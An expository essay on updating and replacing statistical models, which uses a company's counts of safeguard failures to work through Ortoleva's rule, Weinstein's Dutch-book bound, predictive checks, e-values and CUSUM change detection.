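Bayesians object that accepting a model discards information. A company that still gives model B some probability has reason to pay for an audit, especially after a bad month. If it fully believed model A, it would pay nothing, just as people who were certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction saw no use for inspectors.

Levi's theory loses less than this suggests. Suppose the company rejects B, sees four failures in one month and three in the next, and then reopens the question. If it has kept its records and its rule for assigning probabilities, it will now give B a probability of 68%, the same as a Bayesian who never rejected it. But B's probability was zero until then and could not have prompted the company to reopen the question, so the company needs a separate test for when to do so. If B is true, every month of delay is expensive.

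Pragmatists can defend acceptance by pointing out that people have limited foresight, partly because they can do only so much computation. In one of Levi's examples, Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father and learns that Joe is married to Sue, but hasn't yet worked out that Bill is Sue's father-in-law. Unlimited computation would remove gaps like this one and let the company update any number of models every month. The argument that one model is simpler to use would then fail.

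Part of the pragmatist answer would still hold however much computing power the company had, because computation would not give it ideas that nobody has had. Levi doubted that any language available at a given time could express everything a person might come to think. No finite amount of computing can work out Solomonoff's prior exactly. The prior also depends on the programming language used to write the theories down, so two managers could still start from different probabilities.

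Another answer is that people who plan together need shared assumptions. If calculation and communication took no time or effort, everyone in the company could plan from the same mixture of models, with the cost of changing plans already included in expected utility, but only if they first agreed on a prior. Managers who disagree about whether B deserves a probability of 1% or 10% can still agree to work from A, and on what would make them stop. More calculation would not settle their disagreement, so this reason for acting on one model would also hold under those conditions, though only where people disagree about priors.

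Accountability is a weaker reason to act on one model at a time. Model A predicts an average of one failure a month, and outsiders can hold the company to that prediction. But a Bayesian company could publish its models and its prior, and any regulator with unlimited computation could check the calculations. The regulator still could not tell whether the company had chosen a low prior on model B to keep the service running.

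A company that acts on one model could also choose a convenient threshold, but outsiders can judge a threshold without agreeing on a prior. If the company promises to drop Model A after any month with four or more failures, it will wrongly drop it in about 2% of months when A is true. Anyone can calculate that figure from Model A alone, so a regulator and a company can agree on it even if their priors are very different.

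## The keep, test and replace rule

A promise to drop Model A after a month with four or more failures does not specify which model the company should use next. The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for both steps in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012). Under this rule, a person follows Bayes' rule unless the news is too surprising, in which case they go back to the full list of models and choose again. Ortoleva calls this the Hypothesis Testing model because the person rejects a belief if it made the data too improbable, as a statistician would reject a hypothesis.

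### The rule step by step

The rule needs a list of models, a probability for each model as its weight, and a threshold. Ortoleva calls the weights a "prior over priors" because each model is itself a set of probabilities for what might happen. The rule works as follows, where $w(m)$ is the weight on model $m$, $P_m(E)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to a piece of news $E$, and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold.

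1. Adopt the model with the largest weight and base every decision on it alone.
2. When news arrives, look up the probability that the working model gave it. If $P_m(E) > \varepsilon$, keep the model and update its predictions by Bayes' rule.
3. If $P_m(E) \le \varepsilon$, go back to the original weights, multiply each by the probability that its model gave the news, and adopt the model with the largest product $w(m)P_m(E)$. Then update the new model's predictions with the same news.

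So the company still uses Bayes' rule, both within the working model and, after a surprise, across the list of models. Unlike expected utility over many models, its method is to act only on the leading model and ignore the other weights until something surprising happens. It always keeps some weight on B, whereas if it fully believed A in Levi's sense, it would set that weight to zero.

The rule also covers news that had zero probability under the current model. Bayes' rule can't be applied to such news, because it involves dividing by the news's probability. Someone with a threshold of zero updates by Bayes' rule on any news they had considered possible, and picks a new model when something happens that they had ruled out.

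Ortoleva (2010) had already set out the same steps in a working paper also called *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*. The published article's abstract describes them the same way and adds an application to game theory. The working paper gives the example of an investor who could estimate every economic model she can think of and average their forecasts. Ortoleva finds it more realistic that she estimates the few she thinks most likely and looks at the others only after something like a financial crisis. Estimating models costs money, and he cites work by Gilboa and Samuelson suggesting that people who consider complex theories can fit the noise in their data and predict worse. An observer could tell this investor from one who averages only by how they react to a surprise, because before any news arrives both act on a single set of probabilities.

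### The company adopts Model C

Suppose an engineer at the company suspects that the safeguards share a component and all let something through at once when it breaks. Under the engineer's Model C, 85% of months have no failures, and in the other 15% a common fault causes exactly six. The company puts weights of 0.90 on A, 0.06 on B and 0.04 on C. It starts with A, then sees the record that caused trouble before: four months without failures, then one with six.

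| Model | Weight at the start | Probability of the record 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0000094 | 0.0000084 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.000000012 | 0.0000000007 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.078 | 0.0031 |

The record is far too improbable under A for A to pass any reasonable threshold, and C is now favored over A by about 370 to 1, so the company adopts C. When the company compared only A and B, the same five months had left it almost certain that A was right.

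Even under C, the company should carry on as before. Failures average 0.9 a month, so unrestricted operation is worth 7.3 a month, slightly more than under A. Switching to C changes the decision only if six simultaneous failures cost more than about 47, compared with 18 for six separate ones. If they cost 60, perhaps because they bring down a customer's whole system, unrestricted operation is worth 10 − 0.15 × 60 = 1 a month, and the company should restrict the service.

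A company that averaged over the three models, with the same weights, would have suspected C sooner. Model A predicts about one failure a month, so each quiet month multiplies the odds of C against A by 2.3. After four quiet months, the averaging company gives C a 56% probability and puts the chance of six failures in the fifth month at 8.4%, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for the company that acts on A alone. Even if six simultaneous failures cost 60, both companies would run the service unrestricted in the fifth month, because averaging still values doing so at 3.6. But only the averaging company would have had a reason to insure itself or duplicate the shared component. Expected utility has this advantage because it uses weights that the rule tells the company to ignore.

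Now suppose there are two failures in the sixth month. Model C allows only none or six, so it gave this result a probability of zero and is ruled out. B is far behind, so the rule returns the company to A, even though a month like the fifth was almost impossible under A. A version of C that allowed for an occasional stray failure would not have been ruled out, but the rule can select only from models that someone has put on the list.

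### What counts as news

Everything so far assumes that the company knows which probability to compare with the threshold. The obvious choice is the probability of exactly what happened, and it is a bad one. Under A, the probability of a five-month record with $k_1, \dots, k_5$ failures is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{k_1!\,k_2!\,k_3!\,k_4!\,k_5!}.$$

The denominator is never less than one, so no record has a probability above $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%. A company that applies a 1% threshold to exact records will therefore reject A after five months whatever happens, even if there is one failure each month, which is exactly A's average.

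Weinstein warns in a footnote that someone who thinks every sequence of a hundred coin flips is unlikely, and treats each one as grounds for a new model, is certain to be surprised. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests and report whichever one fails. They have to control the overall chance of rejecting a true model, and setting a small threshold for each possible result doesn't do that.

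Ortoleva's third step limits the damage, because a rejected model can be chosen again. After five months with one failure each, C is impossible and B is much less likely than A, so the company readopts A. But the threshold no longer affects which model the company uses. The company uses whichever model is most likely, even by a narrow margin, and loses the stability that made a single working model attractive.

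The company can avoid the trap by deciding beforehand which results count as surprising. For example, it could reject A if any of the five months has six or more failures, an event with a probability of about 0.3% under A. It would then reject A after the record with six failures in the fifth month, but not after an ordinary one.

If the company uses only that summary to choose a replacement in the third step, it will choose B. B started with the larger weight, and the chance of at least one month with six or more failures in five months is 70% under B and 56% under C. C comes out ahead only when the company uses the full record, which includes four months without failures. The company should therefore test A on a summary that it fixed in advance, but choose the new model using the complete record. Ortoleva's rule instead uses the same piece of news to test the old model and choose the new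 one.

The problem gets worse for people who hold several sets of probabilities at once, because adding a set out of caution makes the whole collection easier to reject. Ortoleva extends the rule to someone who judges each action by the most pessimistic set and starts again if even one set gave the news a probability at or below the threshold. Suppose the company applies this rule to both A and B, with a threshold of 2%. A month without failures has a probability of 37% under A but only 1.8% under B, so the best possible month would force the company to throw out both.

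### How little the axioms rule out

Ortoleva derived the rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage derived expected utility. The person maximises expected utility at every moment and disregards outcomes that the news has ruled out. Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency, which would force the person to follow Bayes' rule, with a condition he calls Dynamic Coherence.

Dynamic Coherence constrains the company's choices when its beliefs would form a cycle. Suppose that learning of an attack would make the company sure that a filter had failed, learning of a filter failure would make it sure that a software update was faulty, and learning of a faulty update would make it sure that an attack had occurred. Dynamic Coherence then requires the company to make the same choices whichever of the three it learns. The same applies to longer cycles. A Bayesian automatically meets this condition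 for news with a positive probability.

Ortoleva proves that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when their choices fit the rule for some utilities, weights and threshold. If they are also dynamically consistent, the threshold can be zero, and they are a Bayesian who also has a way to update after events they had given zero probability.

He adds that exactly one model must always have the highest weight after updating, and he considers this much more than a technical detail. Without this requirement, the rule would describe anyone who maximises expected utility at each moment, however erratically their beliefs changed. An observer could give every conceivable model the same weight and set the threshold at one, and whatever the person came to believe would then be among the models tied for the highest weight.

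Weinstein, responding to the article before its publication, argues that the axioms restrict very little even with a single leader. Suppose a company still gives some probability to every state that the news leaves open. If learning $E_1$ makes it sure of $E_2$, then every state in $E_1$ must also be in $E_2$. If learning $E_2$ also makes it sure of $E_3$, and learning $E_3$ makes it sure of $E_1$, then all three are the same event. Dynamic Coherence then requires only that the company react the same way to the same news. The threshold can be anywhere below one, and an observer can choose the weights to fit any change of belief, for example by supplying a separate model for each possible piece of news.

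Weinstein seems to be right about the axioms, but the objection is much weaker against a company that writes down its list, weights and threshold first, which the axioms don't require. Without that commitment, an observer can explain anything by picking the weights afterwards. A company that has committed to weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 has to adopt C after four quiet months and a month with six failures, and anyone can check whether it did.

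### What an occasional replacement costs

Weinstein measures the harm done by occasionally breaking Bayes' rule. He starts with what he calls provisional beliefs, which assign a set of probabilities about the future to every possible record. Bayes' rule need not connect these sets. Wherever it fails to connect one month's beliefs to the next, a paradigm shift has occurred and a Dutch book is possible.

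His main result limits how much the bookmaker can take. If $L$ is the sure loss, $\alpha$ is the probability, under the initial beliefs, that a shift will ever happen, and $S$ is the most that the decision-maker could win or lose in total on bets made after a shift, then

$$L \le \alpha S.$$

If someone thinks there is a 5% chance they will replace their model, and never risks more than $100 after replacing it, any guaranteed loss is at most $5.

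We can prove this by bounding the expected loss under the person's initial beliefs. Until a shift happens, they follow Bayes' rule, so every bet they accept is fair or better under those beliefs. They make the remaining bets only if a shift happens, which has probability $\alpha$, and those bets together lose at most $S$. The whole set of bets therefore has an expected loss of at most $\alpha S$. A guaranteed loss cannot be larger than the expected loss, so it is also at most $\alpha S$.

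In the earlier Dutch book against the company, the shift had a probability of 2.4%, and the company then gave away a ticket that might be worth a dollar. The bound is therefore 2.4 cents, and the bookmaker made about 1.5 cents.

The bound depends on the chance of *ever* replacing the model, which grows with time. Suppose the company starts from A, and A is true. If it drops A after any month with six or more failures, the chance that it will do so within five years is 3.5%. If it drops A after any month with four or more failures, the chance is 68%, and the bound is more than two thirds of the stake. The second rule has a monthly false-alarm rate of only 2%, but a company that tests every month for years needs a lower rate to benefit from Weinstein's result.

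Many of the company's decisions carry no such risk. Weinstein proves that for any set of provisional beliefs there is a Bayesian who would make the same decisions on every bet that does not depend on events after a future shift. The monthly choice between restricted and unrestricted operation is such a bet, because it depends only on the coming month. The company can be exploited only through longer commitments, such as a two-year insurance contract that it signs while using A and cancels after adopting C. The company's approach is also simpler than that of the Bayesian who matches its behaviour, who would need a prior containing every model the company might ever adopt.

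The bound applies whether or not A is true, since it concerns a loss that occurs in every case. It therefore does not measure the losses that come from being wrong. Weinstein accepts this, and wants people to worry less about small inconsistencies so they can focus more on improving their beliefs.

### A budget for changing models

To use the bound, the company has to know that replacement is improbable. That seems to require a list of every record that might change its mind, which is the burden that drove it away from a complete Bayesian prior. Weinstein's solution is a budget. Whenever the company begins to suspect a pattern, it names the future records that would make it switch, and it works out how probable they are under the initial model, given what has happened so far. If $h$ is a point at which it does this and $G_h$ is the set of records it names there, its plan must satisfy

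$$\sum_h P(G_h \mid h) \le \alpha,$$

where the sum covers every such point along the course of events. Weinstein proves that anyone who keeps to this budget has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever switching. The company doesn't have to foresee its future theories. It only has to keep a running total as it thinks of them.

Suppose the budget is 5%, and nobody thinks of Model C until after the month with six failures. The company can't adopt C immediately, because records that have already happened have a conditional probability of one, which is twenty times the budget. It could instead promise to switch if any of the next twelve months has six or more failures. This would use 0.7 percentage points of the budget, and if C is true, there is an 86% chance that such a month will occur in time. It would be better to promise to switch if each of the next four months has either no failures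 or exactly six, which has a probability of 1.8% under A and is certain under C.

If six simultaneous failures cost 60, unrestricted operation earns 2 a month less than restricted operation under C, so waiting four months would cost the company 8 on average. The company would lose this money by giving no credit to an idea somebody had only after the event. Giving no credit is sensible when people can explain any run of bad luck with a new theory. It seems too strict when the next common fault could put the company out of business, or when engineers have taken the system apart and found the broken component, which is evidence for C that the monthly counts don't include.

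### Learning inside a false model

Between replacements, the company learns as if its working model were true, so it can reach wrong conclusions even when nothing surprises it. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2025) examines a researcher who learns in this way. She runs a study only if she finds a simplifying assumption plausible enough, and then updates her beliefs as though the assumption held exactly. Otherwise, she waits for a better opportunity.

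In one of Ellis and Spiegler's examples, a researcher studies altruism, and some of her subjects behave generously because they want to look good. She assumes that her design removes this motive completely. Suppose the true effect is 2, the wish to look good would add 1 if unrestrained, and the experiments she accepts remove only 90% of that on average. Her estimate will settle at 2.1, and she will become certain of it. In this example she also becomes pickier as her confidence grows, and runs fewer studies. For most of the models that interest Ellis and Spiegler, the final belief is almost always wrong.

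The company could make the same mistake by assuming that its monitoring system catches every failure. If the system misses four failures in five at random, and the true average is five a month, the reported counts will follow Model A exactly, but unrestricted operation will be worth −5 a month. The company could discover the problem only by checking the monitoring itself, because no test on the counts would reveal it at any threshold.

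### When actions change the evidence

The company's own decisions may also affect the data. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study this feedback in a simulated central bank. The bank uses one model at a time and tests it as data come in. When the test rejects the model, the bank picks another at random, with a higher chance of picking models that forecast better. The bank wants low inflation and low unemployment. In its data, unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher, a relation economists call the Phillips curve.

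In economist Thomas Sargent's simulated economy, only *unexpected* inflation lowers unemployment. A bank that tries to lower unemployment with inflation leads the public to expect it, and ends up with 5% inflation and no lasting reduction in unemployment. Its forecasts then contain no systematic errors, so the bank sees nothing in its data to correct its belief in a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because the belief leads to a policy that produces data fitting the belief. Occasionally, a run of chance shocks makes the trade-off look weaker. The bank lowers inflation, the new data make the trade-off look weaker still, and inflation falls to zero before the bank slowly rediscovers it.

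Cho and Kasa then give the bank a second model, in which inflation has no effect on unemployment, so the best inflation target is zero. They compare two ways of using the models under the same sequence of shocks. A bank that averages the models by Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, favours the second model for a while, then becomes permanently convinced of the Phillips curve. A bank that selects one model at a time rejects the Phillips curve the first time its estimates break away, switches to the second model and keeps inflation at zero.

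Averaging fails here because the second model is slightly wrong too. It leaves out the effect of the bank's policy on the data. The Phillips curve also misdescribes that effect, but its estimates can adapt to the effect, so the curve fits better and gains probability.

This is a striking result against averaging, but it comes from one simulation, and the averaging bank doesn't experiment to learn more, as a full maximiser of expected utility would. Cho and Kasa mention a 2007 study by Cogley and colleagues in which an averaging bank always finds the truth. In that study, the second model allows correctly for expectations, and the bank already knows each model's parameter values. But Cho and Kasa also cite 2013 work by Evans and colleagues on a market in which prices depend on forecasts. When beliefs affect outcomes strongly enough in that market, averaging often settles on a model with drifting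 parameters, even though the true parameters are constant and the correct model is on the list. So including the correct model doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian will settle on it when the Bayesian's actions affect the evidence. Selection can do better in such cases, though nothing here shows that it usually does.

### Which model the bank ends up using

Cho and Kasa also work out what happens to the selecting bank in the long run. Each model, while in use, can adapt to the data that it helps to produce, so each is capable of passing the test. Rejections happen when a rare run of shocks pushes the estimates far from their usual values. Let $V_i$ measure how hard it is for shocks to do this to model $i$, let $g$ be the weight that the bank gives to each new observation, and let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the bank picks the model after a rejection. The share of time that the bank spends using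 the model is then approximately

$$p_i = \frac{\pi_i e^{V_i/g}}{\sum_j \pi_j e^{V_j/g}}.$$

If one model has a $V$ of 0.2 and another has 0.1, and the bank is equally likely to pick either after a rejection, it uses the first about seven times as much as the second when $g$ is 0.05 and about 22,000 times as much when $g$ is 0.01. As $g$ shrinks toward zero, the bank almost always uses the model with the largest $V$, whatever the chances of picking each model after a rejection, as long as none of them is zero.

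Given the figures from the simulation, the theory predicts that the Phillips curve estimates will break away about once every 105 periods, and those of the second model about once every 300,000 periods, or 25,000 years if a period is a month. The approximation is rough, and the Phillips curve lasted longer than predicted, but the gap between the two models is too large for this to matter much.

A model is hard to replace when feedback from the data is weak or when its estimates are precise. If the data move with the bank's beliefs, an error in those beliefs is hard to see, and the estimates can drift far before anything corrects them. Precise estimates drift less. A model that fits the data badly tends to fail sooner, but the model that lasts may not be the one that fits best, and it need not be true.

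In a second example, the bank keeps the worse of two models for longer. It can estimate the Phillips curve by treating unemployment as the result of inflation, or inflation as the result of unemployment. Both versions ignore the public's expectations, but the second is the worse mistake. It makes the bank overestimate how much unemployment would rise if it reduced inflation, so the bank tolerates more inflation than it would under the first version. It tolerates twice as much if the two kinds of shock are equally large and surprise inflation lowers unemployment one for one. Average unemployment is the same under both versions. The bank keeps the second version longer because unemployment varies more than inflation, which lets the bank estimate the relation more precisely. If the bank judged its models by their results, it would prefer the first.

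This should make the company wary of tests of fit, because a model can pass every test for decades and still lead to large losses. Cho and Kasa suggest studying tests based on outcomes instead. They also give each new model a lenient threshold at first and tighten it over time, because the model's estimates come partly from data produced while the bank followed a different policy. Otherwise the bank would reject every replacement right after adopting it.

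### Wrong models that no rival can beat

Cho and Kasa's bank tests its model without comparing it with a rival. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), the economist Cuimin Ba examines a decision-maker who does compare the two, and who switches when the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour passes a threshold greater than one. Ba says that a model persists against a rival if there is some chance that the decision-maker will eventually settle on it permanently, perhaps after switching back and forth many times.

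A wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true one. Ba proves that this happens exactly when someone using only that model would have some chance of settling into a self-confirming equilibrium. Once they settle there, the model predicts their data perfectly, so even the true model cannot predict better. The person must also start out close to the belief that the equilibrium requires. If they start out less sure of it, Ba can construct a rival that is certain to make them abandon the model.

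Whether a model survives depends heavily on which rivals it is compared with. If a wrong model has no such equilibrium, its predictions don't match the data, and a near neighbour that mixes in a little of the truth can fit better. So a model that survives comparison with all its near neighbours, whatever their form, will survive comparison with any rival. Surviving comparison only with neighbours of the same form is far easier. For example, a monopolist who thinks that demand follows a straight line may compare that line only with other straight lines and never discover that demand is curved.

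Ba's earlier version of the paper gives the example of an investor who underestimates risk. Her model is wrong about how much returns vary, so some other model could outperform it, but she will keep it over similar models if she tries only to match the average return. The company would make the same mistake by watching only its average number of failures. That average is 1 under A and 0.9 under C. If the company compared A only with Poisson models that have slightly different averages, it would never learn about the shared component.

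Considering every possible rival doesn't solve the problem either, because Ba shows that with an unlimited number of rivals even the true model may fail to persist, since some rival will fit the noise. For example, after five months, a model built around the exact record would beat A by at least 148 to 1, since A never gives a record a probability above 0.67%. Ba's results hold again if the person considers a limited number of rivals and sets a high enough threshold for that number. C beats A by about 8,400 to 1 on the company's record, before the weights are applied. This is excellent evidence for C if the engineer proposed it beforehand, but much weaker evidence if they chose "exactly six" after seeing six failures.

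Ba applies the theory to investors with extreme views of the stock market. Very optimistic investors buy shares and gradually learn what the market is like. Very pessimistic investors put their money somewhere safe, so they see nothing that contradicts their view and can stay pessimistic forever.

The company is in the same position with Model B. If it adopts B, it restricts the service, and restricted operation earns 3 a month whichever model is true. A, B and C all predict that result equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them never changes, and the company will never switch back, however low it sets its threshold. If failures actually average one a month, it will earn 4 a month less than it could have for as long as it runs the service. If the company adopts Model A instead, unrestricted operation produces a new count of failures every month, which can provide evidence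 against A. So even though the rule treats the two models alike, it will correct too much confidence in the safeguards much more readily than too little, unless the company pays for evidence while the service is restricted, for example by having staff attack the safeguards.

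## Detecting that a model has failed

Ba's decision-maker drops a model only when a rival predicts better, but the company may not have a good rival. Physicists were in this position around 1900. They knew that Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect didn't fit existing physics. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the need for change was clear before anyone had worked out relativity or quantum mechanics. The company can likewise find that Model A has failed before it knows what to use instead.

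### Checking a model against its own predictions

George Box thought that science alternates between two kinds of inference. Estimation takes a model for granted and works out its unknown quantities, while criticism asks whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), Box splits a model into a part for each job. If $y$ is the data and $\theta$ stands for the unknown quantities, such as a failure rate, then

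$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\, p(y).$$

The first factor on the right is the posterior distribution, which is used for estimation. The second is the probability that the whole model gave to the data beforehand, which is used for criticism. Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in Statistics*, held that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation and can help to compare models, but cannot do the most essential part of criticism. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, concluded that people should rely on a model's Bayesian results only after a check on its predictions has failed to discredit the model.

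The company can easily run such a predictive check by simulating many five-month records from Model A and comparing the largest monthly count in each with the largest in the real record. Under Model A, a month has about a 0.06% chance of six or more failures, so about 0.3% of the simulated records contain such a month. The real record of 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 is therefore very unusual under Model A, and the company can see this without knowing about Models B or C.

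The result depends heavily on which summary the company compares. Model A predicts five failures in five months, and 38% of simulated records have six or more in total. A company that checked only the total would see nothing wrong.

Gelman and Shalizi fit the model to the data before simulating from it, which makes the check more lenient. If the company estimated the failure rate from the record, which includes the burst, it would get 1.2 a month instead of 1, and the share of simulated records with a month as bad as the fifth would rise from 0.3% to about 0.75%. Some Bayesians object that fitting and checking the model on the same data uses the data twice. Gelman replies, in a passage reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), that this only shows that a model fits some features of the data almost automatically. The total number of failures is one of those features here, because a Poisson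 model with an adjustable rate can match any total. The reply is fair as long as the company also checks features that fitting the rate doesn't automatically match, such as how the failures cluster.

In Gelman and Shalizi's example, their first model of American voters assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the survey answers against the model's curves, the two didn't match, which led them to a better model in which the effect varied by state. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They wanted to know how the first model failed and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they drew from it. They weren't trying to prove it false, since they think that anyone with enough data could reject any model in social science, and they never calculated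 the probability that either model was true.

### Does a test need a rival?

Savage suspected that people who test a model without naming an alternative have one in mind anyway. Senn (2015), in *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, recalls Savage's criticism of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher disliked calculating a test's power, which is the probability that it rejects the model when a particular alternative is true, but he was willing to call some tests more sensitive than others. Savage thought this amounted to much the same thing.

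Savage's suspicion fits the company's check. Someone who looks at the largest monthly count is worried about bursts, while someone worried about a gradual rise would look at the total. But the check requires only a worry about bursts, which is much less than a model of them.

*Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2012) shows that checks have little power unless the analyst narrows down the alternatives, and that no test can establish that observations are independent against every possible form of dependence. For example, whatever a company's record is, it can't rule out a process that was bound to produce exactly that record.

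Spanos (2023), in *Statistical Model Validation*, distinguishes tests within a model from tests outside it. Testing whether failures average one or two a month assumes the Poisson model, while testing whether failures follow a Poisson distribution at all goes outside it. He warns that people who run tests outside a model easily commit the fallacy of rejection, in which they treat the old model's failure as proof of the alternative they had in mind. A company that saw six failures in a month and concluded that Model B was true would be making this mistake. Spanos also thinks that missing a bad model is worse at this stage than rejecting a good one, since the analyst can correct a wrongful rejection when revising the model. That is reasonable for a researcher, but less so for a company that loses 4 a month if it restricts the service while it revises the model.

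### Why looking every month causes false alarms

If Model A is true and the company applies a check with a 5% false-alarm rate to each new month's count, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year and 95% after five years. Retesting the whole record each month doesn't solve the problem, because someone who keeps testing at a fixed 5% level will eventually reject a true model. In 1954 the statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

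People who repeatedly check their results while collecting data often don't realize anything is wrong. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known psychology experiment on "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed the result. She explained that the team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and that this had seemed like a way to save money at the time.

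The same mistake is common in monitoring AI products. Many companies use one language model as a judge to score another's answers, and investigate when the scores fall. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested what he describes as the usual way of watching such a judge for changes, a 5% test on a rolling window of recent scores, repeated with every new observation. It raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. Where there was a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods.

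One remedy is to fix the number of checks and divide the 5% among them. Over sixty monthly checks, each can then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, and a rule of rejecting A after any month with six or more failures meets this limit. But the 5% is used up after five years, and the rule ignores evidence that accumulates across months, so the company could have five failures every month for a year without an alarm.

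### Betting against the model

Ramdas and colleagues describe tests that people can check as often as they like. Such a test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets every month against Model A, at odds that would be fair if A were true. If A is true, no strategy can be expected to make money. The more money the gambler makes, the stronger the evidence against A.

The payoff of a single $1 bet is an e-value, which is a quantity that can't be negative and whose expected value is at most one if the model is true. If the bets are exactly fair and the gambler reinvests everything each month, the gambler's fortune is a test martingale. The likelihood ratio between B and A works in this way. A month with $k$ failures multiplies the fortune by $P_B(k)/P_A(k)$, and the expected multiplier under A is

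$$\sum_k P_A(k)\,\frac{P_B(k)}{P_A(k)} = \sum_k P_B(k) = 1.$$

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has little chance of ever getting rich. If $M_t$ is the fortune after $t$ months and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the company will tolerate, Ville's inequality is

$$P_A\!\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, take $\alpha$ as 5% and suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. Choosing when to stop cannot turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the average final fortune is at most $1. If more than 5% of gamblers finished with $20 or more, the average would exceed $1. So a company that rejects A when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it wrongly, even if it checks every month forever. With a bet on B, the actual chance is a little over 1%, because the ratio usually jumps well past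 20 when it crosses.

The earlier record of four failures and then three has a ratio of 40.6, so the company rejects A in the second month. But betting on B does not detect the burst in the record 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, because the gambler loses nearly all the money in the four months without failures.

The company can detect the burst without Model C by making a different bet. Each month it stakes 2% of its fortune on "six or more failures" at A's odds. It loses that 2% in a month without such a burst, and a month with one multiplies its fortune by about 35. After the five-month record the fortune is about $32, so the company rejects A. Ramdas and colleagues show that every exactly fair bet implies an alternative model, in which each outcome's probability is its probability under A multiplied by the bet's payoff for that outcome. The alternative here only raises the probability of a month with six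 or more failures from 0.06% to about 2% and scales down the other probabilities in proportion.

If someone has thought of a full model, it still has advantages. A gambler who bet everything on C would have passed $20 after the four quiet months, before any burst, because quiet months are much more likely under C than under A.

If the company is unsure which bet to make, it can split its stake among several, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. It must choose the shares before it sees the data. If it ran twenty different bets and reported only the best result, Ville's inequality would no longer apply to that result. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that these methods correct for looking many times but not for looking in many places.

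### Detecting a change after a quiet period

So far we have assumed that A is either true or false from the start, but a model can also be right for a year and then become wrong, perhaps because customers start using the agents differently. While failures average one a month, the logarithm of the ratio between B and A falls by about 1.6 a month, and after a year the gambler has almost nothing left. If the average then rises to four a month, the ratio takes almost nine months to reach 20, and unrestricted operation loses 5 in each of those months.

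CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1}, 1),$$

where $L_n$ is the likelihood ratio for month $n$ alone. If the gambler has less than $1 at the end of a month, somebody tops the fortune up to $1 before the next bet. Taking logarithms turns this into a running total that can't carry a deficit forward, which explains the name. On the record of 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, CUSUM with a bet on B ignores the quiet months and reaches 204. It is also the best possible method in one sense. If the company knows the distributions before and after the change, no other rule with equally rare false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

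Shin and colleagues extended the method to cases where nobody knows the distributions. They tried it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's margin of victory or defeat in each game between 2010 and 2018, with a threshold that allows at most one false alarm per thousand games on average. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to CUSUM because the top-ups add money that wasn't won by betting, so the company will eventually get a false alarm even if A stays true forever. Statisticians therefore use the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm. With a threshold of 20 and a bet on B, the average run length is about 150 months, and the chance of a false alarm within five years is about one in three. Weinstein's bound on Dutch-book losses also no longer helps the company, because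 it depends on the chance of ever replacing the model.

A test can have a long average run length, meaning the average time to a false alarm, and still often raise false alarms early. For example, if a test raises a false alarm in the first month half the time and after two hundred years otherwise, its average run length is about a century. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a large family of tests avoids this problem. If such a test has threshold $b$, the chance of a false alarm within $t$ months is at most $t/b$. CUSUM belongs to this family, so a threshold of 1,200 keeps the chance of a false alarm within five years at 5% or less.

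### How long detection takes

Suppose failures really average $\lambda$ a month, and the company bets on exactly that rate against Model A. The logarithm of its fortune then grows by $\lambda \ln \lambda - \lambda + 1$ a month on average, so the time to reach a threshold of 20 is about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda \ln \lambda - \lambda + 1}.$$

| True average failures a month | Unrestricted operation earns | Months to detect, betting on the true rate | Months to detect, stake split equally over all three rates |
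|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 28 | 38 |

The formula leaves out overshoot, the amount by which the ratio jumps past the threshold. With monthly counts, the true average delay at four failures a month is closer to 2.2 months than 1.2.

The company doesn't know the true rate. If it bets only on B but failures average two a month, its fortune tends to shrink and it will probably never detect the error. Splitting the stake over several rates removes this danger and adds a fairly small delay to detection.

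Small errors take far longer to detect than large ones, but here the company loses nothing by taking eight months to notice a rate of two a month. Such a delay is a problem when the harm is rare and severe, because a small change in its probability can then matter a great deal.

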